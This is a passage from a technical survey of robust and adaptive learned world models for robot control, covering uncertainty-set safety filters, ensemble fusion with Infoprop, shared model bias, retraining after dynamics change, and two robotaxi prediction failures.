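where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure, U(z, a) is the uncertainty set, and E is the average over next states z′ drawn from p. The equation resembles the one for robust decision processes, but it tracks the smallest safety margin along the way instead of adding up rewards. If the value after a proposed action is positive, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action it has found.

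Two networks play this game in imagined rollouts. One chooses the robot's actions, and the other, the adversary, adds a correction to the predicted distribution. Penalties enforce the limits on this correction, so it can exceed them slightly. Seo and Bajcsy prove that the exact solution never overestimates safety if the real dynamics lie in the set, but the networks only approximate that solution.

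The set also lets the adversary choose again at every step, as nature did in the drone example. In the fried-egg task, the adversary could make the spatula slippery at one step and sticky at the next.

### The simulated car

The car drives at 1 metre per second and must avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres. The world model receives only images. In one version, disturbances push the car by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. In the other, the steering randomly reverses, so a command to turn right may turn the car left.

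Seo and Bajcsy knew the true equations, so they could calculate the states from which a worst-case disturbance would force a crash. A missed danger is one of these states that the safety filter classifies as safe, and a false alarm is a safe state that it classifies as dangerous. They also tested each filter in 1,000 runs, half of which would have crashed under the worst disturbance without the filter.

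| Safety filter | Missed dangers, position pushed | False alarms, position pushed | Failures, position pushed | Failures, steering reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, plans for the average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 11.4% |
| Plans for the worst of ten sampled predictions | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Plans against the calibrated adversary | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

The adversary searches directly for a bad outcome, while ten random samples may not include one. When the position was uncertain, sampling missed fewer dangers than the adversary, but it raised seven times as many false alarms and more of its runs failed.

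### Sensitivity to the size of the set

Seo and Bajcsy then changed one part of the uncertainty set at a time.

| Uncertainty set | Missed dangers, position pushed | False alarms, position pushed | Missed dangers, steering reversed | False alarms, steering reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Half the radius | 27.1% | 0.1% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Twice the radius | 0.7% | 73.3% | 2.2% | 12.6% |
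| No out-of-distribution limit | 0.0% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary distance instead of relative entropy | 25.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

With half the radius, the safety filter is not much better than the nominal one when disturbances push the car, and with twice the radius, it treats most safe states as dangerous. Doubling the radius lets an adversary that only shifts the mean move it just 41 per cent further, because relative entropy grows with the square of the shift.

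The storeroom's relative-entropy filter is much less sensitive to its tolerance than the world model is. Doubling the tolerance from 0.031 to 0.062 raises the mean squared error with a correct model by 25 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.190, and hardly changes the error under drift. The H-infinity filter's sensitivity to γ is closer to the world model's. Halving 1/γ² from 0.9 raises the error under drift from 0.235 to 0.58, and doubling it is impossible because the existence condition eventually fails for any value above 1. Part of the world model's sensitivity probably comes from its rollouts, where the adversary can use the larger tolerance at every step.

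Calibration gives the designer a procedure for choosing the radius, which H-infinity design lacks for γ. But it fits the set to disturbances like those in the recordings, and the car's training and calibration data contained the same random disturbances as the tests. A set calibrated on data that lack a disturbance may not cover it, like a storeroom filter tuned on recordings made with the heater off. An engineer who suspects there is a heater can lower γ without recordings of one.

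### Robot arms

In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's friction, mass and bounciness varied, and the robot couldn't measure them. With a control policy from DreamerV3, a successor to PlaNet, the arm succeeded in 44 per cent of runs and failed in 54 per cent. The nominal safety filter made almost no difference, but the robust one raised successes to 73 per cent and cut failures to 19 per cent. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the out-of-distribution limit, the arm never completed the task.

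The robust filter also helped when the block's properties were fixed, with a failure rate of 18 per cent compared with 39 per cent for the nominal filter. In that test, the remaining uncertainty came from what the cameras couldn't resolve and from errors in the world model.

In another test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed the commands from 100 successful runs by a human operator under 20 different sets of block properties. Without a safety filter, 33 per cent of the replays succeeded and 47 per cent failed. With the robust filter, failures fell to 11 per cent, but successes rose only to 34 per cent. The filter's caution therefore left the task unfinished in most of the replays it saved from failure.

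The researchers tested the fried-egg task on a real arm, counting a dropped or flipped egg as a failure. They covered the spatula with different tapes to vary its friction, and the robust filter cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. In a second experiment, a policy proposed eight short action sequences and the world model picked the one with the best outcome against the adversary. This raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent, but each method had only 20 trials (7 successes against 14), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

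Calibration for the real arm used only 50 trajectories, so the procedure can't certify a risk of leaving the set below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The guarantee applies to trajectories like the recorded ones, but the adversary is designed to steer rollouts towards unusual outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that this may weaken the guarantee. They also note that the adversary can't produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent.

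### Adversarial rollouts at run time

A designer can also add the adversary after training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) does this with simulated robots. The robots' states consist of physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so ordinary distance can measure the size of a disturbance. At each step of a rollout, the adversary shifts the predicted state by up to a radius r, in whichever direction most lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward. The planner then looks for actions that do well in these pessimistic rollouts. The agent needs no retraining, so an operator can choose the radius when the robot goes into use.

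Herremans and colleagues changed the damping and gearing of a simulated arm and the torso mass and friction of a one-legged hopping robot. In every case, their planner lost less performance than the unmodified policy. The adversary often accounted for the entire benefit on the hopper, but planning without an adversary provided much of the benefit on the arm.

The planner also uses MOReL's safeguard, which ends a rollout when two networks in the ensemble disagree too much. Without it, the arm performed worse than with its original policy. The search was meant to make the agent more robust, but it increased model exploitation by leading to situations that the model predicted incorrectly.

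An intermediate radius again worked best. On the hopper with a changed torso mass, values between 0.045 and 0.075 worked about equally well, and 0.12 reduced performance. Longer rollouts helped at first, but beyond 70 steps the model's errors grew explosively, so the researchers used 40. They tuned the radius by raising it until performance under normal conditions collapsed, then tightening the cut-off, and repeating both steps until robustness stopped improving. Designers of H-infinity filters choose γ by similar trial and error. Because the researchers used measured robustness to tune the settings, those settings may partly reflect the particular changes they tested.

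With 20-step rollouts, the extra planning took about a tenth of a second per action on the hopper, which would be slow for a real legged robot. The method also has no guarantee for rollouts longer than one step, because the adversary attacks a reward estimate that the agent learned under normal conditions.

### Fusing an ensemble like a set of sensors

Infoprop, a method that Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe, does not plan for the worst case. It tries to use the model only where the model is accurate. Each network in an ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and Infoprop treats these predictions as readings from several noisy sensors that measure the same thing. For a single number such as the storeroom temperature, it works as follows:

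1. Average the inverses of the networks' variances, and invert the result to get a fused variance σ². The fused mean μ gives more weight to networks with smaller variances.
2. Compute the disagreement D, the average squared distance of the networks' means from μ.
3. Set the gain K = σ²/(σ² + D).
4. Draw a prediction x̂ from a randomly chosen network, and continue the rollout from a random value with mean μ + K(x̂ − μ) and variance (1 − K)σ².

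If the sensors were independent, their inverse variances would add, and each extra sensor would reduce the uncertainty. Averaging the inverse variances is more cautious, which makes sense because networks trained on overlapping data may share errors.

The gain has the same form as the Kalman gain P⁻/(P⁻ + r), with the system's own randomness in place of the prediction variance and the networks' disagreement in place of the sensor noise. If two networks predict 20.0 and 20.2 degrees, each with a variance of 0.01, then μ is 20.1, D is 0.01 and K is 0.5. The correction moves a drawn prediction of 20.3 to 20.2, with a remaining variance of 0.005. Over many draws, the next temperature has a variance of 0.01, which is the networks' estimate of the system's own randomness. Without the correction, the variance would be 0.02, because the networks' disagreement would count as randomness in the room.

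The remaining variance measures how much information about the real state the step has lost. Infoprop ends a rollout if a single step loses too much, which usually means the model has reached states its training data covers poorly. It also adds up the losses and ends the rollout when the total passes a second threshold, since many small errors can make a rollout as inaccurate as one large error can.

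### Learning on a real robot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop in *Learning to Race in Minutes* to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, to race around a track. The robot can't measure its full state directly, so the world model learned to predict the next output of the onboard state estimator from a short history of estimates and motor commands. This way, the model could learn the estimator's behaviour along with the robot's.

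Training began with a minute of data from a person steering by joystick while a conventional controller kept the robot upright. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11. It then averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller. It had also learned to take fast corners with controlled slips, which are hard to simulate from physical principles.

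The experiment shows that a learned model can be accurate enough to train a demanding skill quickly. It provides less evidence of how much the uncertainty handling contributed, because Subhasish and colleagues report a single training run and no comparison on the robot without Infoprop. The baseline was also not a specialised racing controller, because nobody had designed a controller for this task.

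### Fewer failures during exploration

The same group has used Infoprop to make learning safer. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter entirely in imagined rollouts. A rollout counts as a failure if the robot falls over or enters a region where the model is too uncertain. The filter keeps the real robot in the familiar region, and the data collected there improve the model. The familiar region then grows, so the next version of the filter can be less restrictive. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe-learning methods, with equal or better task performance. It has no formal guarantee.

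*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) combines Infoprop with set-membership ideas. Before each action, its safety filter predicts ellipsoids meant to contain every possible future state. These ellipsoids must stay within the safety limits and in regions where Infoprop's gain, averaged over the state variables, is high. The paper proves that the ellipsoids contain the real outcomes if the noise is bounded, the networks don't understate it, the dynamics are smooth enough, and the model has no bias in the trusted region. The experiments used a simplified version of the filter, and substantially fewer failures occurred during training than with earlier safety filters based on neural networks.

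### Errors that every network shares

The assumption of no bias is the hardest to check, because ensemble disagreement doesn't measure bias. Suppose an engineer fits five models to different recordings of the storeroom, all made with the heater off, and none of the models has a drift term. All five predict no change in the average temperature, so D is zero, K is 1, and Infoprop registers no loss of information. With the heater on, a long rollout ends up far from the real temperature, but neither stopping rule ends it. More recordings with the heater off would not help, because the models would still agree on the same wrong answer. The innovations would reveal the heater once real readings arrived, but ensemble disagreement doesn't use them.

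*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a world model for a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle. The model was trained only on collision-free drives, which contain little variety in steering near the obstacle because most other commands would have caused a crash. The model therefore learned that steering has little effect there. As the tested commands moved further from those in the data, disagreement within an ensemble sometimes fell, because all the networks shared the same mistake.

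Yu and colleagues explain why such errors escape detection. Suppose each extra unit of steering moves the real next state by at least 1 unit but moves the model's prediction by at most 0.1. The prediction error then grows by at least 0.9 per unit of steering, while the prediction, which the detector relies on, changes by at most 0.1. They add a term to the training objective that penalises the model when its predictions respond weakly to the controls in regions well covered by the training data. In their experiments, which included navigation with a real robot, this made unfamiliar actions easier to detect and planning safer.

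In models that learn from images, disagreement can also fade during a rollout as the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated movement tasks and followed rollouts of 50 steps. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar situation, the disagreement between five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar situations, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The latent dynamics seem to pull rollouts back towards states that were common in training, whether or not the robot would actually go there. Those states tended to have high rewards, so the models also overestimated the reward.

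In a comparison model that worked with joint positions and speeds, however, rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, and the disagreement rose with the error. This may be why limits based on disagreement have worked well for robots that measure such quantities, including the Mini Wheelbot. Seo and Bajcsy's out-of-distribution limit would probably not detect the problem in latent models either, since the rollout ends up in states that look familiar. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn their latent space. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it.

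## Experiments: learned world models after the dynamics change

The uncertainty sets in the last section came from recordings, so they protect a robot only against conditions like the recorded ones. A worn motor or a heavier load can take the real dynamics outside that range. The robot can then keep planning with its old world model or retrain it on what it observes after the change.

### A hidden rule

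*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) isolates a change of dynamics in a simple world. The agent sees a ring of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step it flips one cell, and then a rule sets every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight bits, and there are 256 rules. The agent has 32 steps to set every cell to 0. The rule stays the same throughout an episode, but the agent never sees it directly. Pan trained agents on one group of rules and tested them on 30 others, keeping the goal, observations and actions the same.

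| Agent | Success on training rules | Success on held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| World model in the style of DreamerV3 | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Best model-free agent | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Bayesian filter over candidate rules | 27.3% | 20.2% |

All seven trained agents lost between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points. The world model's drop was therefore similar to the others' in absolute terms, although it started from the lowest rate. Its one-step prediction error rose only from 0.12 on the training rules to 0.15 on the held-out ones. This suggests that the model had not learned to infer the rule even during training, and that most of its problems were present before the change.

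The rates are low partly because all 32 cells have to be right, which some rules make very hard or impossible. Even a planner that knew the true rule and tried 512 random action sequences at each step succeeded in 18.7 per cent of episodes, though the Bayesian filter did better. The held-out rules may also be harder than the training rules. Pan classifies 22 of the 30 as chaotic, and in a run with one attempt per rule, the planner with the true rule failed on all 22. Part of each agent's drop may therefore come from harder rules rather than unfamiliar ones.

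The Bayesian filter starts with equal belief in every candidate rule and lowers its belief in those that contradict what it observes. It then picks the action with the best mix of expected progress and expected information about the rule. On a random tape, all eight patterns usually appear somewhere, so a single step typically reveals the whole rule. The filter can identify that rule only if it is on its list of candidates. Pan ran the filter with two lists, one of only the training rules and one of all the rules, but does not state which list produced the reported rates.

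The meaning of the drop from 27.3 to 20.2 per cent depends on which rules are on the filter's list. If the list includes every rule, the filter could identify a held-out rule as easily as a familiar one, so the drop would have to come from the held-out rules being harder. If it includes only the training rules, the first step would usually contradict every candidate, just as a reading can leave a set-membership estimator with an empty set. The filter would then continue only because Pan leaves each contradicted rule a small probability.

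### Changes of appearance and changes of motion

When agents plan from camera images, a change in how things look can reduce performance as much as a change in how they move. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three world models trained on expert demonstrations. The task was Push-T, a simulation in which a small pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target.

| Test condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
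|---|---|---|---|
| Situations from expert recordings | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Situations from random behaviour, nothing else changed | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| New background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| New block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| New block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| New block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| New pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

Like the second row, the rows below it use situations from random behaviour, so the right baselines for them are 51, 51 and 20 per cent. Starting positions and goals unlike those in the demonstrations had already lowered success by 27 to 72 percentage points before any change to the task.

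A new background colour doesn't change how the block moves. It corresponds to an error in the filter's matrix H, which relates the state to the measurement. The encoder misreads the image, and the rollout starts from the wrong latent state. A new size or shape changes the image too, but it also changes where the pusher touches the block and therefore how the block moves. These tests can't separate the two effects. Changing only the mass or the friction would separate them. The platform allows this, but the published breakdown doesn't include it.

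Prediction error was a poor guide to failure. It rose as conditions moved away from the training data, but within each condition, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. This fits the theory of model exploitation, in which the ranking of plans matters. An alarm based on prediction error could therefore warn an operator that conditions had changed, but not that the next plan would fail. The planner also had little chance to correct its mistakes, because it carried out 25 steps before using another image and an episode lasted at most 50 steps.

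### A neglected lag

Engineers sometimes leave out part of the dynamics because it seems too fast to matter. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) examined a motor with a short lag between the command and the resulting force. The controllers tested used only the motor's angle and speed and ignored the lag.

The researchers compared two ways of learning a controller from data. The model-based method estimates a linear model of the motor and computes the best controller for it. The model-free method estimates the long-run penalty for each action directly. In both cases, they made the controller gentler until it had a set stability margin, then measured how long the motor took to get from 10 to 90 per cent of a commanded change. The table gives all times as multiples of the motor's main time constant.

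| Neglected lag | Rise time, model-based | Rise time, model-free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 23.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 71.9 |

The model-free method still had a modelling error because, like the model-based controller, it assumes that angle and speed make up the whole state, and the lag makes that assumption false. The model-based controller also had to give up some speed for stability, but far less than the model-free method did. This is one linear example with two modelled variables, so a neural world model might not tolerate a lag as well. The test also used a stability margin that an engineer could not calculate without knowing about the lag.

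### Retraining the predictor

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, let the model go on learning after the change. They started from LeWorldModel, one of the models in the Push-T tests. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts future latent states without reconstructing images. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The planner compares candidate plans in the model, and the agent carries out the first five actions of the best one.
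2. The encoder turns the new image into a latent state.
3. The method compares this state with the one the model predicts from the same actions.
4. Once enough new data have arrived, it adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce this error on a random batch of everything recorded since the change.

Only the predictor learns. The network that scores predicted states stays fixed, and so does the encoder, which gives the predictor a stable target. The agent receives no reward from its environment. The error in step 3 corresponds to the innovation, but JEPA-TTT uses it to correct the model instead of the state estimate, much as the least-mean-squares rule does.

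Zhang and colleagues tested two changes in each of four simulated tasks. In Push-T, one change rotated the pusher's commands by 90 degrees and the other rotated the block's movement when the pusher touched it. In Two-Room, where the agent has to pass through a doorway, the changes rotated the commands by an angle that depended on the agent's position. In Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm, the rotations were similar but depended on the arm's posture. In Cube, where a robot arm has to reach a point above a cube, the changes mixed up the arm's three directions of movement, in one case with a delay.

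The table gives task scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the two changes in each task. The last column is for a new model trained on 3,000 episodes recorded after the change.

| Task | Before the change | Frozen model | Retrained, average over 500 episodes | Retrained, best | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Two-Room | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
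| Reacher | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Retraining improved the score for all eight changes. A model-free agent that also kept learning, and could see the true score, averaged only 0.28. The overall score returned to 0.68, but recovery differed between tasks. On Reacher, retraining recovered little more than half of the lost score, while on Push-T the score ended well above its level before the change. Some of the Push-T gain came from extra practice at the task, since the best score also rose from 0.27 to 0.36 when Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure without changing anything.

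After 500 episodes, the error of five-step rollouts in latent space had fallen by 83 per cent on average. It fell least, by 45 per cent, for the change to how the block responds to contact in Push-T, yet the score in that case rose from 0.13 to 0.62. In Reacher, the error fell by 77 and 82 per cent, but the agent still scored far below its old score.

### Guarding against the same changes

A worst-case planner would struggle with several of these changes. Suppose a fault rotates a robot's commands by an unknown angle of up to θ in either direction. If the robot doesn't learn the angle, its best worst-case choice is to aim straight at its goal, which guarantees progress of cos θ per unit of movement. That is 26 per cent at 75 degrees, the largest rotation in Two-Room, and zero at 90 degrees. In Reacher the rotation can exceed 150 degrees, and if the uncertainty set includes such angles, no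 command guarantees any progress. However, a single observed movement reveals the angle at that point. Zhang and colleagues did not test a worst-case planner, so this conclusion rests only on geometry.

Retraining requires the agent to act on a wrong model while it collects the data. The 500 episodes amount to 25,000 actions in three of the tasks and 150,000 in Push-T. In a simulator, a bad action only lowers the score, but a real arm whose commands came out rotated by 90 degrees could damage itself or its surroundings in the first episode. JEPA-TTT does not restrict the agent's actions while the model is poor. A safety filter could, but it would need a separate model that was still accurate after the change.

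The method could probably learn faster. With the settings used for the table, it makes only a few hundred weight updates over the 500 episodes in the shorter tasks. A variant that used smaller batches, and therefore updated more often, had an average score of 0.64 instead of 0.57.

### How long to remember

A test of memory compared two versions of the same variant. One kept what it had learned from one episode to the next, and the other restored the original model at the start of each episode. Both made the same number of updates. The version that kept its learning averaged 0.64, and the other averaged 0.27, no better than the frozen model after rounding.

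AdaJEPA, a method Ying Wang and colleagues published in 2026, also starts afresh in every episode. It averaged 0.30 when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the eight changes. They had to adapt it first, because AdaJEPA normally plans towards an image of the goal and their tasks don't provide one, so the figure doesn't measure the original method.

These tests favour a long memory because each has a single, lasting change, such as a replaced motor or a bent arm. Loads, floors and weather change repeatedly, and a model that has adapted to one load may be wrong for the next. JEPA-TTT never discards old recordings. If a fault lasted 500 episodes and the dynamics then returned to normal, five-sixths of the stored data would still come from the faulty period 100 episodes later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test repeated changes, or whether the model forgets the original dynamics.

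Adaptation also slightly lowered Reacher's score in the test where the dynamics did not change, from 1.00 to an average of 0.94. The average score over the four tasks hardly changed.

### Drifting dynamics

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, analysed how much data an agent should keep when the dynamics change gradually. Their theory uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and an error bar for every input. With high probability, the prediction error is at most

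β × (the model's error bar) + ξ × (the drift since the oldest data in use),

where β and ξ depend on how much data the agent keeps. The error bar depends on where the agent has collected data, but not on what happened there, just as a Kalman filter's P does not depend on the readings. It therefore leaves out the drift. An agent that keeps everything becomes more and more confident in an average of past dynamics, like the storeroom filter with q set to zero.

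Iten and colleagues limit the memory in one of two ways. The agent either clears its data at regular intervals or keeps only the most recent episodes. They bound its total shortfall compared with an agent that always has the best policy for the current dynamics. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bound is

N/√p + D·p^(3/2),

where N is the number of episodes, p the number of episodes kept and D the total drift. Keeping more data reduces the left-hand term and increases the right-hand one, and the sum is smallest when p is proportional to √(N/D). If the dynamics drift four times as fast, the best memory is half as long. If the drift continues at a constant rate, the best memory stays the same length however long the agent runs, and the bound on the average shortfall never shrinks to zero. The storeroom filter similarly settles at a fixed gain because it expects the temperature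 to keep moving.

The agent also receives a bonus for going where its model is uncertain, the opposite of the pessimism in most worst-case planners. The bonus produces informative data quickly, but it suits systems in which mistakes do little harm.

Iten and colleagues gradually halved the strength of the motor in a simulated pendulum. Both versions with limited memory recovered, but the one that kept all its data did not. In further simulations with neural networks, all three versions did about equally well until the dynamics began to change, and then limited memory helped. The neural versions also periodically moved their weights part of the way back towards random values, which may explain some of the improvement. This can't explain the recovery in the pendulum test, which used no neural networks.

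The researchers also tested the method on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park at a target. At full power, the best manoeuvre was an aggressive slide. From the 14th episode on, they gradually reduced the maximum throttle until sliding no longer worked and the car had to park normally. After 30 episodes, the agent that periodically cleared its data could park, but the one that kept all its data could not. This hardware evidence is unusually clear because the researchers caused the model error themselves and knew exactly what it was.

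In these experiments, the researchers tuned the memory length. They suggest that a later version could set it from the data, and that abrupt or cyclic changes still need testing. A limited memory may do badly with cyclic changes, because the agent would discard data shortly before they became useful again.

### Faulty data

None of these adaptation experiments included a broken sensor. Because the methods treat a mismatch between prediction and observation as evidence about the dynamics, a sensor fault could make the learned dynamics wrong. In the storeroom, a thermometer whose reading drifts up by 0.1 degrees per step produces the same readings as a working thermometer with the heater on. A filter that estimates the rate of warming would learn a rise that isn't happening, and would keep predicting it for some time after someone replaced the thermometer.

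A frozen camera would have a similar effect on JEPA-TTT. Every new image would match the last one whatever the agent did, so the training would push the predictor towards predicting that actions have no effect. The planner would then have little basis for choosing between plans. The false recordings would also stay in the stored data after the camera recovered.

Discarding large prediction errors, as spacecraft filters often do, is risky here because a real change of dynamics also begins with them. Hakuto-R's software rejected a working altimeter in this way. Keeping an unaltered copy of the original model, like the backup trajectory in NASA's handbook, would be safer. An operator could then return to that copy, but only after someone had found the fault.

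### Robots and cars in use

Outside such controlled tests, it is harder to attribute a failure to the dynamics model, because several conditions usually change at once. In *DREAMSTEER*, Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained robot-arm policy in a new laboratory, where the robot, its low-level controller, the cameras, the lighting and the objects all differed from those used in development. At regular intervals, a frozen world model predicted the outcomes of 13 short action sequences, some from the policy and some simple preset movements, and a separate network chose the most promising one.

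With this help, the arm succeeded in 53 of 80 attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it in a container, compared with 19 of 80 for the policy alone. When the researchers chose at random among the same kinds of candidates, the arm never succeeded. A world model can thus remain useful for ranking actions in a new setting without retraining, although each choice took about 13 seconds. The trials didn't measure how wrong the model's dynamics were. Cui and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to other causes, saying that sometimes none of the candidates was good and sometimes the scoring network could not distinguish the outcomes using a single camera view.

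Two older accidents involving automated cars are easier to trace to a prediction error, because the companies investigated them. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, the software had predicted the motion of the bus's rear section from that of its front section, which the car could no longer see. Cruise said the software relied on this prediction instead of what the rear section was doing. In filter terms, the software gave too little weight to the measurement of the rear section.

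In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo reported that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo's account does not establish whether a learned component was at fault, but the second car repeated the first car's error, which illustrates a drawback of keeping a model frozen. Waymo later corrected the software across its fleet. Automatic retraining might have been quicker, but retraining on fleet data can also spread an error from one faulty sensor to every car.
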